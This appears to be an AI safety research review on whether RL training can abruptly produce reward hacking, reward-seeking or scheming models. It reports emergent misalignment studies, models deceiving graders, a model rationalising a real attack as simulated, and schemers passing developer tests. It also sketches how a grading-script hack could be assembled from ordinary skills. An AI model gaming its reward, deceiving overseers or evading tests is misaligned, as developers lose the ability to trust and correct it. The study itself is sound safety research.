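Training on easy problems can also lead a model to change its method. Abdulsalam and colleagues limited the length of their model's answers so that it could not solve the harder string-rewriting problems one step at a time. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. With only a pass-or-fail reward, the model learned to combine several steps into one and solved some of those problems within 16 attempts. The combined steps became common only after thousands of updates. They earned no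 separate reward, but 60 percent of the training problems were short enough to solve the old way, so the model could earn reward while it learned to combine steps.

Partial credit is ordinary in training. Wu and Tang gave half a point for a program that compiled. Graders that use a list of criteria partly reward incomplete answers, and rewards based on similarity can too. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small model rewarded for how closely it copied strings learned to copy them exactly, with a sudden jump. When only exact copies were rewarded, its score stayed at zero.

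A few demonstrations may also be enough. After 100 examples of combined operations, one of the Qwen models that had been stuck in Qu's experiment solved 6 percent of test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45 percent.

Practice on other Manufactoria puzzles can replace partial credit, but not reliably. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, practice on matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on comparing binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not. The pattern puzzles presumably helped because they also require the factory to keep track of a partial match.

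All of these bridges led to tasks that the researchers wanted the model to learn, but a model could learn a complicated reward hack in the same way if the hack's parts were useful in other tasks. For example, a hack might require finding the grading script, working out what it checks and editing a file that it reads. A model might learn to search for scripts while fixing bugs, to read tests while writing programs and to edit configuration files while installing software, earning legitimate reward for each. It would then only need to combine these skills to carry out the complete hack. Qu's stuck models show that having every skill doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them, and none of these experiments tested whether legitimate tasks can build a bridge to a hack. But a large training run contains many thousands of tasks, and developers don't usually check what the skills they reward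 could combine to produce.

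## Whether a sudden shift could produce a scheming model

A model that combined legitimate skills into a complicated hack would have found a new way to earn reward. A schemer differs from an honest model in its goals, which are harder to observe than its methods.

Changing a model's circumstances can help show whether it has a goal or only a method. Here, a model has a goal if it switches methods whenever it comes to believe that a different one will produce the same result. For scheming, that result must also come after the episode ends. There is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change quickly and broadly, and some evidence that training makes behaviour depend on expected reward, but hardly any that an abrupt shift has given a model a long-term goal.

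### Dispositions that change within a few steps

The evidence on speed comes mostly from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training, as in the insecure-code result. Edward Turner and collaborators reported an abrupt version in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They froze a model's weights and trained only the simplest form of adapter, a small set of added weights. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, across several model families and sizes. The same paper cites Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the gradient's size peaked, so the internal change apparently came first, as in modular addition.

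How sudden the change looks also depends on which trait researchers measure. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model every two steps while it trained on bad medical advice. The model made things up more often from step 2. Malicious answers appeared only at steps 14 to 16, but by step 20 they scored 31 or 47 out of 100, depending on how bad the advice was. When the model trained on wrong mathematics instead, it made things up but showed almost no malice.

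In larger models, the misbehaviour can begin after the model has learned its task. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 of 40, when its alignment still barely differed from that of the secure-code copy. Its alignment then fell sharply. Only 2 of the 12 open models showed the effect with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

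Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did not find a clean transition in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice with the same simple kind of adapter. They saw a spike in the adapter's path around step 200, but it did not coincide with the misbehaviour and did not recur when they later repeated the training. This is one model and mainly one dataset, so it doesn't refute the other results, but it makes the internal signature look less dependable than the change in behaviour.

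Rao and colleagues also alternated between training the model on bad advice and on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. The earlier good training had therefore given it little protection, which is evidence against the persistence claim.

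### A character that was already there

These shifts can be fast partly because training doesn't have to build the new disposition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening one internal feature, called the toxic persona, made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) also reports a persona direction with a causal role in Qwen2.5 models.

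Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in narrow areas such as car maintenance and found broad misalignment in many cases. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they took the result as a sign that the model already contained something like the misaligned character. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

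The starting model also seems to matter more than the path training takes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, looking for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples. But the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

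None of these models was scheming, however. They gave malicious answers to harmless questions, which a schemer would avoid. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the misbehaviour with 35 small steps of training on correct code, but a schemer would already be writing correct code, so training on the same examples would correct very little.

A model that shifts to reward hacking doesn't reliably develop a malicious character either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic result in which models that learned to hack became broadly misaligned. The open models in the study often learned to hack, but the misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved 65 percent of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5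 percent on a general set of questions.

### Which motives survive selection

Different motives can produce identical behaviour in training, so reward alone can't determine which ones an AI develops. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to predict those motives anyway. It describes an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns (pieces of thinking that influence its actions) and bases its predictions on how strongly each pattern's actions cause training to keep that pattern.

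When a coding agent writes a program that passes the tests, the rollout gets a high reward. The update strengthens the thinking that produced the program, and this thinking then influences the deployed model and what it goes on to do in the world. The model could be aiming for any of these results.

| Kind of motive | What it aims at | Why it can score well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A patchwork of things that tend to precede reward, such as passing tests or pleasing users | Training has tuned the patchwork to its tasks |
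| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being selected for deployment | It favours whatever training selects |
| Schemer | Something that power after deployment would bring | It has to be selected before it can get that power |

An honest motive scores as well as these only when the reward has no flaws. When cheating scores higher, a model that just wants to do the intended task gets less reward. Developers can narrow this gap with inoculation prompting, in which they request the hack in the training prompt so that hacking no longer conflicts with following instructions.

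*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expands on the middle row of the table. A model might want high reward for the whole episode, or only for its current action. It might also want to influence how the deployed model behaves, even if that means getting less reward. Redwood Research calls this last kind of model an influence-seeker. It differs from a schemer mainly in its time horizon, because it cares about being selected and not about the decades afterwards.

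If several motives score equally well in training, which one the model develops depends on what Redwood Research calls implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes one motive more likely than another. Simplicity favours both fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal applies to every task. But a schemer must also reason, in effect, that it should earn reward only if doing so serves its long-term goal. Checking that condition never changes its behaviour in training, so this reasoning may weaken or never develop.

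Redwood Research expects the final motive to score close to the maximum if selection is strong and path dependence doesn't keep training from trying certain motives. The reachability claim is that path dependence does keep training from trying scheming motives.

### Reward-seeking can grow in small steps

The barrier to reward-seeking looks much lower. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

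A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the opposite. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The belief therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. This is much better evidence of a goal than a count of hacks, because the two conditions differed only in the model's beliefs about what earns reward and what its developers want.

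Two versions can't show whether the change between them was sudden. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader trended upward during the run, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence that thinking about the grader increases training reward. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

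The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) asks when such thinking should take over. Suppose a model reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed at a rate s and the others at a rate h, so the expected reward is

ps + (1 − p)h.

Let z, x and y be the log-odds of p, s and h. For a single task, following the gradient gives

dz/dt = αp(1 − p)(s − h)

dx/dt = βps(1 − s)

dy/dt = γ(1 − p)h(1 − h).

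The constants α, β and γ describe how easily each quantity changes. The equation for z is the earlier rule for a hack, with s − h as the extra reward. In the other two equations, each skill improves only when the model practises it. Reward-seeking therefore wins if it takes over before the ordinary skill catches up, or if its own skill improves fast enough.

If training includes N similar tasks, and a change on one carries over to each of the others at a fraction c of its size, then α becomes α(1 + (N − 1)c). Habits that work on only one task gain little from the added tasks, but reasoning about what a grader wants may gain more because it may work on all of them.

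The equations are easy to solve if reasoning about reward always succeeds and carries over fully between tasks, the ordinary skill starts at 50 percent and doesn't carry over at all, and α equals γ. For this case, the table shows how many tasks it takes for reward-seeking to make up half of all attempts by the time the ordinary skill reaches 99 percent.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Tasks needed |
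|---|---|
| 1% | about 18 |
| 0.1% | about 180 |
| 0.01% | about 1,800 |

*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its simulations, where the boundary is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If this is right, more diverse training can compensate for a very low starting probability, and a large developer may have many thousands of tasks.

The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic: that every rollout is one of two kinds, that transfer between tasks adds up linearly, and that the ordinary skill doesn't help the reward-seeking one. Readers objected that if reasoning about reward is merely added to the ordinary skill for each task, a model may do better to improve that skill and skip the extra reasoning. They also noted that arithmetic carries over between many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

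The most important assumption is that s is larger than h. The wish to do what the user intends is about as general as the wish for reward. If the grader always rewarded what the user intended, a capable model could score equally well with either goal, and diversity would give reward-seeking no advantage. Much of the advantage presumably comes from flawed graders, or from tasks where the model has to guess what counts as success.

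### A different character for each context

*Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a single trait that spreads from task to task. *RL creates split personas* (2026) suggests that training may instead teach a model to adopt whichever character earns the most reward in the current context. The persona selection model describes how training refines one assistant character. According to *RL creates split personas*, heavy reinforcement learning can then split that character into several.

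Suppose some difficult coding tasks reward cheating while ordinary conversations reward honesty. Each successful cheat makes the model slightly more willing to cheat in general, and also on tasks of that kind in particular. Training on the conversations reverses much of the general change but leaves part of the specific one. The model keeps its honest character where honesty is still rewarded, and a developer who tests it in conversation may see only that character.

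The essay's main example is from Anthropic's investigation of its models' actions on real websites. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. If training often rewarded hacks on realistic networks and never penalised them, the model sometimes benefited from believing that a network was simulated and never from believing that it was real.

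The essay also suggests that training could lead a model to a flagrant hack it initially had no chance of producing, which bears on the reachability claim. Rewarding a slightly bad action could make the model somewhat more like a character who does bad things. Worse actions would then become likely enough for training to reward them in turn. The essay reports no new experiments and presents this idea with less confidence than its main claim.

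A model that took on a different character in each context would be harder to inspect, but this split wouldn't naturally lead to scheming. A schemer needs one long-term goal that directs its behaviour in conversations, coding tasks and tests alike. Training that rewards separate characters doesn't encourage a model to develop such a goal.

### Where reward stops pushing

Training can shift a model from ordinary helpfulness to reward-seeking wherever thinking about reward earns the model slightly more reward than not thinking about it. The shift could look sudden, as the hacks did in the LeetCode runs.

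A competent reward-seeker already does whatever scores highest, so becoming a schemer can't raise its reward. In Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" story, scheming closes the gap between the model's reward and the maximum. If reward-seeking closes that gap first, the gradient no longer pushes the model toward scheming. A sudden shift to reward-seeking might therefore make a later shift to scheming less likely, although a reward-seeker still isn't safe.

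Scheming could still win if it and reward-seeking grow at the same time from an ordinary start. Suppose both motives always earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Reward-seeking begins in 0.1 percent of rollouts and scheming in 0.01 percent. Under the plain update rule, scheming has reached only about 0.04 percent by the time reward-seeking reaches 99 percent. If the starting shares were reversed, scheming would win by the same margin.

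Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern rich-get-richer dynamics and treats undetermined motives as a special case. This kind of path dependence gives little reassurance, because the outcome depends on a small difference at the start that the reward curve would never show. The calculation assumes that every rollout has one clear motive and that neither motive strengthens the other.

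### The routes that remain

Reward-seeking trains a model in skills that a schemer also needs: understanding its situation, working out what graders check, and choosing actions for their later effects. If scheming is like the parity task, reward-seeking would leave fewer parts for training to find together, perhaps only the long-term goal. The best reply is that the last part would still earn no reward. Qu's stuck models never combined the operations they had mastered, even though combining them would have earned reward.

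Pretraining text contains many stories about AI systems that hide their plans, and a model might adopt such a character whole. Emergent misalignment shows that training can bring out a malicious character quickly. If a scheming character emerged this way, Carlsmith's incrementalism objection would have little force, because it concerns goals that training has to build gradually.

Defenders reply that something in training must favour this character over others. Rewarding honest work doesn't, because an honest assistant would behave the same way. Rewarding cheats might, because a deceptive character is more likely to cheat than an honest one. But a character that simply wants a high score explains cheating at least as well. A reply to *RL creates split personas* mentions an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, trained on a broad range of hacks, became very reward-seeking but not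 broadly misaligned.

Motives that earn the same reward could drift, becoming stronger or weaker by chance. If almost any long-term goal can support scheming, there may be many more ways to drift into scheming than out of it. However, GRPO makes no update when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, so drift requires a difference in reward that is unrelated to these motives. Drift would also rarely strengthen a motive that almost never influences a rollout.

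Training may leave a rare schemer in place even if, as defenders might point out, it wastes effort on extra reasoning. The same arithmetic makes removal slow. Suppose scheming lowers reward by 0.01 and appears in 0.04 percent of rollouts, with reward-seeking in the rest. Halving scheming's share would take about 250 times as long as reward-seeking takes to grow from 0.1 percent to half of all rollouts when reward-seeking has a full-point advantage. A penalty on large weights might remove the extra reasoning sooner, but nobody has shown that it does.

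A capable model may reflect on its own goals while it works and pass its conclusions to other copies through shared notes or memory. Redwood Research expects this process to favour long-term goals, because a model that wants reward now has little reason to preserve that desire. The behavioral selection model mostly leaves reflection out, and the reachability claim doesn't cover it, since the change in goals need not come from a gradient step. The change could also be abrupt. A defender of path-dependence reassurance can answer that reflection can't favour long-term goals in a model that has none. Real models probably have a mixture of motives, so the disagreement is about how large the long-term part is and whether it grows. There is very little evidence on either question.

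### Selection by developers

The strongest argument for reconsidering the risk is about selection by developers rather than by the gradient. Redwood Research points out that developers discard or retrain models that look misaligned, which can give schemers an advantage over reward-seekers even though both earn the same reward in training.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container. In theory, a model that wants only reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker or schemer should decline because it expects the developers to react.

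Suppose that 99 of every 100 misaligned candidate models are reward-seekers and one is a schemer. If a test catches 95 percent of the reward-seekers and 5 percent of the schemers, schemers make up about 16 percent of the misaligned models that pass. After a second test with the same detection rates and independent errors, schemers make up about 78 percent. Their share rises because the tests remove most of the reward-seekers, without turning any model into a schemer.

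The defenders' best answer is that this requires some of the candidates to be schemers, and if the reachability claim holds, there may be none. Developers can also respond to a failed test by looking for the cause instead of training until the model passes. Redwood Research doubts that companies in a race will always investigate, because a visibly misaligned model may still be very useful.

### Premises that experiments could test

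The argument depends heavily on how often the starting model reasons like a schemer, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Sampling can miss a rare scheming motive just as it can miss a rare hack, and a model may have such a motive without expressing it in its written reasoning.

*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to test the earlier step. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward at a known rate, train it on single tasks, and measure how far that reasoning spreads to tasks outside its training. They would then train it on several tasks at once and check whether reward-seeking takes over when it starts at a lower rate. The same design could include a small, known fraction of scheming reasoning that earns equal reward. If that fraction grew faster than the simple calculation predicts, shared reasoning or some other influence would be contributing to its growth.

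Monitoring the model's activations might help during such a run. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in the activations of 468 saved versions of small models. Their monitors missed 1.8 percent of the misaligned versions and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the others. But researchers can check such a monitor against behaviour only because emergent misalignment is visible in a model's answers, and a well-hidden schemer's answers would not allow an equivalent check.

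Højmark and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, but a variation on their method might. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader's score determines which model the company deploys, and another on documents saying that the score has no later effect. A model that pursues reward for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases, while a schemer should follow it only in the first. The test would work only if the model believed the documents, and a capable schemer would have good reason to doubt them.
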